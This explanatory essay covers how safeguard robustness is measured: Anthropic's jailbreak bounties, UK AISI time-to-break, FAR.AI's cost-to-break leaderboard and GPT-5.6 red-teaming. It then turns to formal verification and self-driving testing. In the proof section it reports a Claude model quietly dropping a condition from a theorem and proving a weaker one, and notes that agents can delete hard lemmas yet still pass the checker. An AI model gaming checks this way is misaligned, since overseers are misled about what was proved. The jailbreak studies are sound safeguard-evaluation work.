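Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests with human attackers. In the first, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded.

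The prototype cost too much to run and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a cheaper version, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 4.4% got past this version, compared with 86% for the model alone.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The goal was again a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that gets detailed answers to every question. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. The four shared $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. Bounties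 cost little per hour of effort because most participants earn nothing.

The two results could easily come from equally strong safeguards. At a rate of one break per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of attempts would produce about 0.8 breaks on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 44%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic later tested four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Participants again had eight questions. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and the answer counted if it scored at least half as well. A jailbreak was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on at least six questions, and universal if it worked on all eight. Maximum rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

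| Design, oldest first | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 100 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 28 |
| Internal monitor, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |

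The newest design monitors the main model's internal activity at almost no cost and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. If the oldest design cost about as much as the version Anthropic described in 2025, the newest adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest design.

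The saving in computing cost is clear, but the gain in security is much less certain. One high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the oldest design's rate of 19 per million. If the newest design were no better than the oldest, a test of this size would still produce at most one high-risk finding about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half the questions and the model behind the safeguards across these tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

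### Why hours are not independent trials

The rule of three does not apply to the hours experts spend trying to break a model's safeguards, because those hours are neither independent of one another nor a fair sample of the attacks the developer is worried about. If it did apply, 3,000 hours without a break would mean, with 95% confidence, at most one break per 1,000 hours.

An expert's later hours of work build on the earlier ones. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest design took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one that defeated the second design took 100. The only high-risk finding against the newest design took 30. The 183 participants in the 2025 test averaged about 16 hours each, for a reported total of 3,000. Some must have spent far longer, but many probably stopped before the stage at which breaks usually come. The same total would have tested the system even less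 thoroughly if 3,000 people had worked for an hour each, and more thoroughly if thirty people had worked for 100 hours each.

Counting people is sounder than counting hours. If none of 183 participants succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort. This is not very reassuring, because up to 16 of every 1,000 such attackers could still succeed, and the first can tell the others how.

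Differences in skill make the result even harder to interpret. Suppose one attacker in 500 can always break a system within 40 hours, and nobody else can break it at all. A test with 183 participants then has a 69% chance of including none of these attackers, and giving the same participants more hours would not lower that chance.

Future attackers may also differ from the people who enter bounties. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the third design without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who had seen only the bounty's result would have wrongly concluded that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

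Some differences make safeguards easier to break in tests than in real attacks. Anthropic points out that participants in the demonstration had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found. Because the differences between tests and real attacks bias the results in both directions, there is no simple way to convert hours spent in a bounty into a failure rate against real attackers.

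### Time to break

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so whether experts eventually succeed doesn't distinguish strong systems from weak ones. Time-to-break, the amount of expert effort before the first success, can still show the difference. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses it to compare the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes of expert time on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

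The 40-fold rise is based on one attack per model. If break times varied as much as waiting times between random events, the break times of two equally secure models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in twenty. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the first model had a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new jailbreak. But the institute doesn't say whether the models came from the same developer, so the comparison doesn't show how fast any one company improved.

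Time-to-break is a limited measure because the work of finding a jailbreak only has to be done once and attackers can share the result. Breaking the first model took ten minutes because somebody else had already found the weakness. Once a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop becomes public, the next attacker may need only minutes. The protection that a long time-to-break gives therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices a break and repairs it.

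A single figure per model can also be misleading. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found models with openly available weights about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitors.

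The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation in models' robustness to how much work developers put into safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. This suggests that spending on safeguards improves robustness and that developers can't rely on smarter models to be safer. The evidence doesn't show how much robustness each extra dollar buys, since companies rarely publish what they spend.

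### Cost to break

Cost-to-break measures an attacker's effort in money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used it in July 2026 for a public leaderboard of four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources. These components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which they tried 1,000 at random and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

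The test included 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
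|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

When an expert rather than chance chose the combinations, the share that worked rose from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, since random and expert combinations did best in the same areas. The expert found nothing on the other two models, but could only combine the same building blocks, not invent new ones.

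The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking. The $58 for Grok is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, many of which may be variants of one idea. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. The result was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the areas where random search succeeded. The two methods sometimes give very different figures. For Grok's cyber safeguards, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, while the stricter method gives $206. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

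The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three, which suits this test better than it suits expert hours because Timm and colleagues drew the combinations at random from a defined pool. No successes in 1,000 draws means that at most about 0.3% of the pool works, so a pool of 100 million could still contain about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The result shows that random search is an expensive way to find one, but it provides little evidence of how many exist.

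The figure is also a poor measure of a particular model's strength. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, so Grok's biological safeguards get the same $14,200 as Claude's. The figure also seems too high for an attacker who drops unpromising combinations early. Doing so cuts the typical estimate for Gemini from $3,300 to $393, because the attacker abandons most combinations after eight attempts instead of about 100. It should save even more on a model where almost everything fails, but the published bound is $14,200 with or without early stopping. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread in cost is therefore doubtful. The ranking of the models is much more reliable, because chance could hardly produce 63 successes on one model, 18 on another and none on the rest.

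A bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because these cost too much to run at scale. FAR.AI's announcement calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore omits the attacks most likely to succeed against Claude and GPT-5.6.

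### GPT-5.6 under different tests

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of test can matter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model in July. At an assumed one or two dollars an hour, the searches cost about a million dollars. The best jailbreak they found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and none after repairs. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before release.

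The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model in several rounds, while OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak the institute reported. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks, apparently without making it less capable. The institute still expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and the rounds described in the system card show no sign of saturation.

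FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its release and found no universal jailbreak. The two organisations also got different results on the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found nothing, while The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI may therefore have faced stronger safeguards than the institute did.

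The institute also had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. For GPT-5.6, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider without this access would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak. The access helps testers find faults to repair, but it makes their results less reliable for estimating how long a real attacker would take. The jailbreaks are still real, because an attacker who learns of one can use it without knowing how the institute found it.

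These findings also show that assurance against one class of attack does not carry over to another. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 heavily against prompt injection, using attacks from GPT-Red. On the harder of two prompt-injection tests in the system card, the score rose from 0.70 for GPT-5.4 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate jailbreak test, run without the product's extra safeguards, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. One reason may be that a model resists most prompt injections by putting the user's wishes above instructions from a web page or an email, which doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

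Evidence that safeguards work in one subject may also not apply to another, even within the same class of attack. The monitoring system caught 95% of OpenAI's own difficult biological test cases and 81% of its difficult cyber ones. Even if a thorough search found no biological jailbreaks, that would therefore be weak evidence about safeguards against cyber misuse.

### Reading a red-team exercise that finds nothing

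A red team's failure to break a model's safeguards means more if the same team and methods have broken comparable ones. This is Kaur's test of a red-team campaign, and FAR.AI's leaderboard meets it for the attacks the leaderboard covers, since the same 1,500 combinations broke two of the four models. A team's own history can serve the same purpose. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Timm and colleagues write that in recent tests by their team and others, the companies' current safeguards were much more robust than earlier ones, though still imperfect. That comparison is more informative than a failed attempt by a team with no record of success.

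On the first two of Anthropic's four designs, 5 of the 15 high-risk findings were universal jailbreaks. If about a third of high-risk findings are universal in general, a test that produces only one will include no universal jailbreak about two times in three. Participants made only one high-risk finding against the newest design, so the fact that it wasn't universal adds little information. Readers can't see this from a report that gives only the number of universal jailbreaks.

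The safeguards tested must be the ones that users get. Cunningham and colleagues found in their own tests that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is. After release, a lack of reported breaks is weak evidence of security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers regularly get around safeguards but have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

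Returns diminish quickly with more hours of the same kind of testing. Even if hours were independent trials, doubling them without finding a break would only halve the upper bound. A new team can find a break much faster, as the experts outside Anthropic's bounty and the institute's testers both did. After a long bounty that finds no breaks, a developer will usually learn more by paying a small team with different skills, tools and access than by extending the bounty.

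## Formal proof, its entry cost and what it covers

A formal proof covers every input that its specification describes, including those nobody has thought of, whereas red-teaming and fuzzing cover only the inputs tried. Proving a property takes a large amount of work before it provides the first guarantee, because an unfinished proof establishes very little.

### Why a proof pays off only when it is complete

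A specification for a sorting program might require that, for any list of numbers, the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. Testers can check this for a few million lists, while a proof establishes it for every possible list. The exact wording matters, because if the specification left out "the same numbers", a program that always returns an empty list would meet it.

Engineers write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Its proof checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the checker can skip the proof and read only the theorem to see whether it states the guarantee they need.

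Proofs about large programs rely on invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One example is that every reference in memory leads to an object of the right type. Suppose a program has twenty operations that change memory, and engineers have proved that nineteen preserve this invariant. The twentieth could still corrupt the memory that the others use, so the engineers can't yet guarantee much about the running program. Assurance stays close to zero for most of the effort, then jumps when they finish the last case.

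Some projects have worked for years without reaching the threshold. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1970s attempt at UCLA to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years, the team had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. A later project, Verisoft-XT, tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, but gave up on that proof and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised substitute.

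The threshold is less severe than these cases suggest. Engineers find bugs throughout the work, long before assurance increases. They can also get a useful guarantee sooner by choosing a smaller target, such as one library or one property.

### What the seL4 proof cost

The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that manages memory and keeps programs apart). According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The first proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle and covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or the code that starts the machine.

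The team finished this proof in July 2009. It shows that everything the C code can do is something the specification allows, so the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Klein and colleagues later added up the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
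| Estimated proof for a new kernel of the same kind | 6 |
| Later proof that programs can't change data without permission | 0.6 |
| Later proof that programs can't learn data without permission | 3.4 |
| Later proof that the compiled code matches the C | 2 |

The figure of 6 person-years for a second proof is a forecast by the people who did the first, for a team using the same methods, and nobody had measured it by building a second kernel. The forecast drop from 11 person-years to 6 is evidence of learning, and a second project would also avoid most of the 9 spent on tools. If the first proof took 20 person-years and each later one took 6, five kernels would average about 9 each.

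The later security proofs are firmer evidence of increasing returns, because the team completed them. They proved the rule about changing data on the specification, which is much simpler than the C code, and the existing proof carried the result over to the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving the rule directly on the code would have taken roughly ten times as long. The rule about learning data was harder to carry over, so the team first had to revise the specification and update the old proofs, which took almost half of the 3.4 person-years.

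The proof of the C code also found 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had found before the proof began in earnest. Many were simple typos that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison is unfair to testing, since the 16 turned up in ordinary use, not in a dedicated test campaign.

The whole effort, including the kernel itself, cost $362 per line of code. A second kernel would cost an estimated $127 per line, or 8 person-years in all, about twice what a standard costing tool predicts for an ordinary kernel with no special assurance. Klein and colleagues concluded that halving the cost of verification again would make verified software of this size competitive with ordinary software.

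### The upkeep of a proof

A proof applies to one version of the code, so engineers have to repair it after each change. Klein and colleagues give four examples:

| Change to seL4 | Time to write | Time to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week or less |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
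| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The effort needed to verify a change depends much more on how many invariants it disturbs than on how much code it touches. Adding reply permissions altered less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof, because it broke assumptions that engineers had used throughout the kernel. But the team no longer has to fix bugs in the code it has verified.

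Updating verified code also has diminishing returns. The team's fastest unverified version of one central operation took 188 processor cycles, compared with 227 for the verified version. They could have proved the faster version correct, but small speed gains often did not justify the work of proving the code again.

New hardware requires further proof work. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, finished the proof of correct behaviour on 64-bit ARM processors in 2024. It finished proving the rule about changing data in 2025 and the rule about learning data in August 2026. Although the theorems were familiar by then, going from the first proof to the last on this type of processor still took more than two years.

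### Random testing against a verified compiler

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, allow a more direct comparison between proof and testing. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq to develop.

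Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority probably had a bug. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Each of the commercial compilers crashed and produced wrong code within a few hours of testing.

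Using Csmith, Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in a part the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from an error in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. They also found a handful of crashes. None of the wrong-code bugs was in the verified optimisation stages, although every other compiler they tested had wrong-code bugs in its optimisation stages. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the unverified part. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the new development version after about six years of processor time.

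CompCert does less optimisation than GCC or LLVM, so it would probably have fewer bugs even without a proof. But that can't easily explain why six CPU-years of testing found no such bugs. The result is strong evidence that the proof worked as intended, and that random testing was still worth paying for in the parts it didn't cover.

### Where verified systems still fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that coordinate data across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. Reviewing the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

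| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No guarantee that the system carries out a request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted check could pass an incorrect program |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could smuggle in extra commands |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching specifically for errors in the protocols, which are hard to get right and have many errors in mature unverified systems. The proofs had removed these difficult bugs but left some basic ones. One server, for example, assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when the network split one in two.

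The faulty specifications and connecting code came to only a few hundred lines in a typical system, a tiny fraction of what the proofs assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for just these parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. After a proof, even a small testing budget can find many of the remaining bugs if testers use it to check the proof's assumptions.

### How AI changes the entry cost

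*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that formal proofs will become worthwhile for many more programs if language models write them. For most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs.

Measured success rates rose quickly. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports an AI system that proved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, or 52%. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27%, on a different sample. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proofs about systems software written in Rust, a programming language. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 92% of 460 tasks in the easier of two settings, at an average of 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. In the harder setting it succeeded on 87%, but the time doubled and the cost almost quadrupled, to about $52.

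By July 2026 a general coding agent could prove every lemma, or intermediate theorem, in core parts of an expert library. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proofs from four core parts of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. A single hard lemma can take an expert days to prove. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas again in about 380 hours of model time, without expert help. It proved 79% of them on the first attempt, and none needed more than 28 retries. On another library, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one theorem in eight, it proved all 318.

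The Iris proofs had long been public, so the model might have memorized some of them. Kan and colleagues cut off its internet access and found that, apart from trivial cases, its proofs differed from the originals. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved those too, although Rocq versions of the same material existed.

A more important limit is that the model received the exact statement of every lemma, after people had decided what to prove and divided the argument into manageable steps. The experiment shows that writing the proofs has become cheap, but it does not measure the cost of designing a verification project from scratch.

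*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes something closer to a complete project. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of a compiler in about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a similar proof of 5,300 lines, but they had to invent the technique, and the model could use their proof as a template. When Paraskevopoulou first asked the model to finish an abandoned partial proof, it stalled. The 96 hours are calendar time, during which an expert supervised on and off. Nobody recorded the expert's hours, so the saving in human labour is unknown.

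In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and secure messaging, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions about it. The paper estimates that supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than for comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, however, the proof rules out only runtime errors, such as crashes. The prover could not detect some defects, and resolving them took known test cases, trials with other software or human review.

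### Proofs too long for people to read

AI companies have since applied the approach at a much larger scale. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that had supplied programs for Böhme and Falk's fuzzing study. The work is an example of a step change because, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), it still exposed bugs that had escaped detection for years.

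AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core encryption of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, 2026).

Nobody can read millions of lines, so confidence in a proof depends on the theorem and the checker. Models sometimes change the theorem. In Paraskevopoulou's project, Claude hit an obstacle in the part about programs that never finish. Without saying so, it removed a condition from the statement and proved the weaker version. The change came to light only when a later step needed the original statement. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent free to edit files can also delete a difficult lemma and still leave a file that passes the checker, so their software checks that every target lemma is still present and unaltered.

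Readers of AI-written proofs need similar safeguards. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that such code is valuable evidence once someone has run certain tests on it, and that for many of these papers nobody had yet run them systematically.

The checkers have had faults too. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in Lean's checker, which had needed two public post-mortems that August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision, along with a proof that the checker's logic is consistent. That checker has also been translated into another programming language to guard against compiler errors,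 since the two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same error. Running several checkers costs little, so faults in the checkers are the easiest of the remaining weaknesses to reduce.

AI may also lower the cost of maintenance. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, counts maintenance among the largest costs of formal proof, because a small change to a program can affect many proofs. It reports that language models are good at making the scattered edits this requires. But the studies of Iris and seL4 measured how well models write proofs for fixed code. To measure the saving on maintenance, researchers would have to follow a verified program through several years of changes like those in the seL4 table.

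### Why neural networks remain hard to verify

These successes concern ordinary code. Engineers could also prove that the software running a neural network does its arithmetic correctly, but this wouldn't show that the model is safe, because the same software can run a dangerous one. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, which nobody wrote to follow a design.

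Tools that verify neural networks usually start with a range of possible inputs and calculate, layer by layer, bounds on the values each neuron could take. If the resulting output range lies within the permitted outputs, the property being checked holds for every input in the starting range.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x + 1, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 1. A tool that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates that the first is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so it can conclude only that the output is between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove, for example, that the output is at least 0.5.

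The tool can tighten the bound by splitting the input range in half. For x between 0 and 0.5, one neuron lies between 1 and 1.5 and the other between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5. The other half of the range gives the same bound, which completes the proof. Better tools also track how neurons depend on the input, and would get the exact answer at once in this example.

Real networks are harder because many neurons have two modes, passing on a positive value but replacing a negative one with zero. If the bounds don't show which mode a neuron is in, the tool may have to check both. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so ten more undecided neurons can multiply the work by about a thousand. Tools avoid most of these cases in practice, but the bounds tend to loosen with each layer.

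An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools. One of its standard tests uses small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. A typical property is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The tests have also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The largest language models have thousands of times as many. For image classifiers, the usual property is that no slight change to a particular picture changes its label. A proof of this covers only that picture.

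Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer would still need a specification. For the aircraft networks, dangerous situations can be specified as ranges of distance, speed and angle. No comparable formula defines a harmless answer, because harm depends on what the answer means, who is asking and what they do with it. Automatic judges can disagree widely about the same answers, as they did in Biroli's experiments. A developer could choose one judge and prove that the model never produces an answer it would flag, but the proof would rely on that judge's definition of harm, including its mistakes.

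### Whether cheap proof will change AI assurance

The strongest case for formal proof is in verifying the software around a model. The seL4 theorems apply to any program that runs on the kernel, however that program works. A developer could therefore confine an AI agent with a verified system and guarantee which files the agent can reach, without having to understand its weights. The guarantee would cover attacks nobody has tried, which no amount of red-teaming can do. It would also address the bugs in surrounding software that worked as jailbreaks in Anthropic's red-teaming. As AI-written proofs get cheaper, developers can afford to verify much more than a small kernel.

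Sceptics can reply that many of the harms people fear from AI pass through channels the developer deliberately opened. An agent allowed to send email can send a fraudulent message without breaking any access rule, and a chatbot can explain how to make a poison without any software bug. Confinement proofs also depend on the hardware behaving as assumed. The original seL4 proof, for instance, does not cover information that leaks through a processor's caches (small stores of recently used data), so an attacker could look for leaks there.

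Both arguments are sound, and they concern different requirements. Cheap proof will probably improve assurance about access, isolation and encryption well before it can support any broad claim about what a model will say. Its value will also depend on how well people can write and review specifications, and the new methods have only partly reduced the cost of that work. Kan and colleagues suggest having AI write the specifications next. That would lower the entry cost further, but if the same model wrote the code, the specification and the proof, all three could contain the same misunderstanding and the proof would still pass the checker.

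## Self-driving cars and the cost of showing that failures are rare

Safe driving is about as hard to specify as a harmless answer, so most evidence that a self-driving car is safe comes from trials on real roads or in simulators. Driving is also the clearest case for estimating the cost of this evidence, because governments have long recorded how far people drive and how often they crash.

### How many miles a safety claim takes

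Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If H is that rate per mile, the rule of three, with each mile as a trial, gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher:

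n = −ln(0.05) / H = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. Google's 55 test cars covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles in total, and with two it takes about 580 million. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of driving the first 275 million miles without a death, compared with 74% for a fleet that is 90% safer.

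Kalra and Paddock also considered two more demanding claims, and repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

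The second claim takes billions of miles because precision depends on the number of deaths observed. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so its relative error shrinks only as 1/√x. Getting within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

For the third claim, the gap between two death rates has to stand out from chance variation. If H is again the human rate and λ is the car's, the distance is

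n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The first constant sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. The gap is squared in the formula, so a smaller improvement takes far more miles to show. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that a self-driving car's death rate was low by test-driving it before release. They recommended other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. They also warned that the human death rate used as a benchmark changes over time. The American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the drivers of 1994 would have had a much higher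 death rate than the drivers of 2013.

### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem earlier, with stricter targets. At 25 miles an hour, human driving leads to about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a rate about 270 times lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

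*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. One computer with that failure rate would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed once. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would cut this to 114 years, but a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

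Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from earlier failures and repairs, still require very long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted one to experimental data on six programs. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell roughly fourfold with each bug removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. The forecast also assumes that a trend observed only down to about 8 failures in 10,000 inputs would continue down to 3 in a quadrillion.

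Littlewood and Strigini found steep diminishing returns at much lower reliability. In records from a command and control system, testing time rose about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The estimate therefore grew roughly as the square root of testing time, more slowly than under the k/t rule described earlier, where the two grow in proportion.

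They also considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. For this observer, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance that it survives another t₀ hours is therefore one half, so an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

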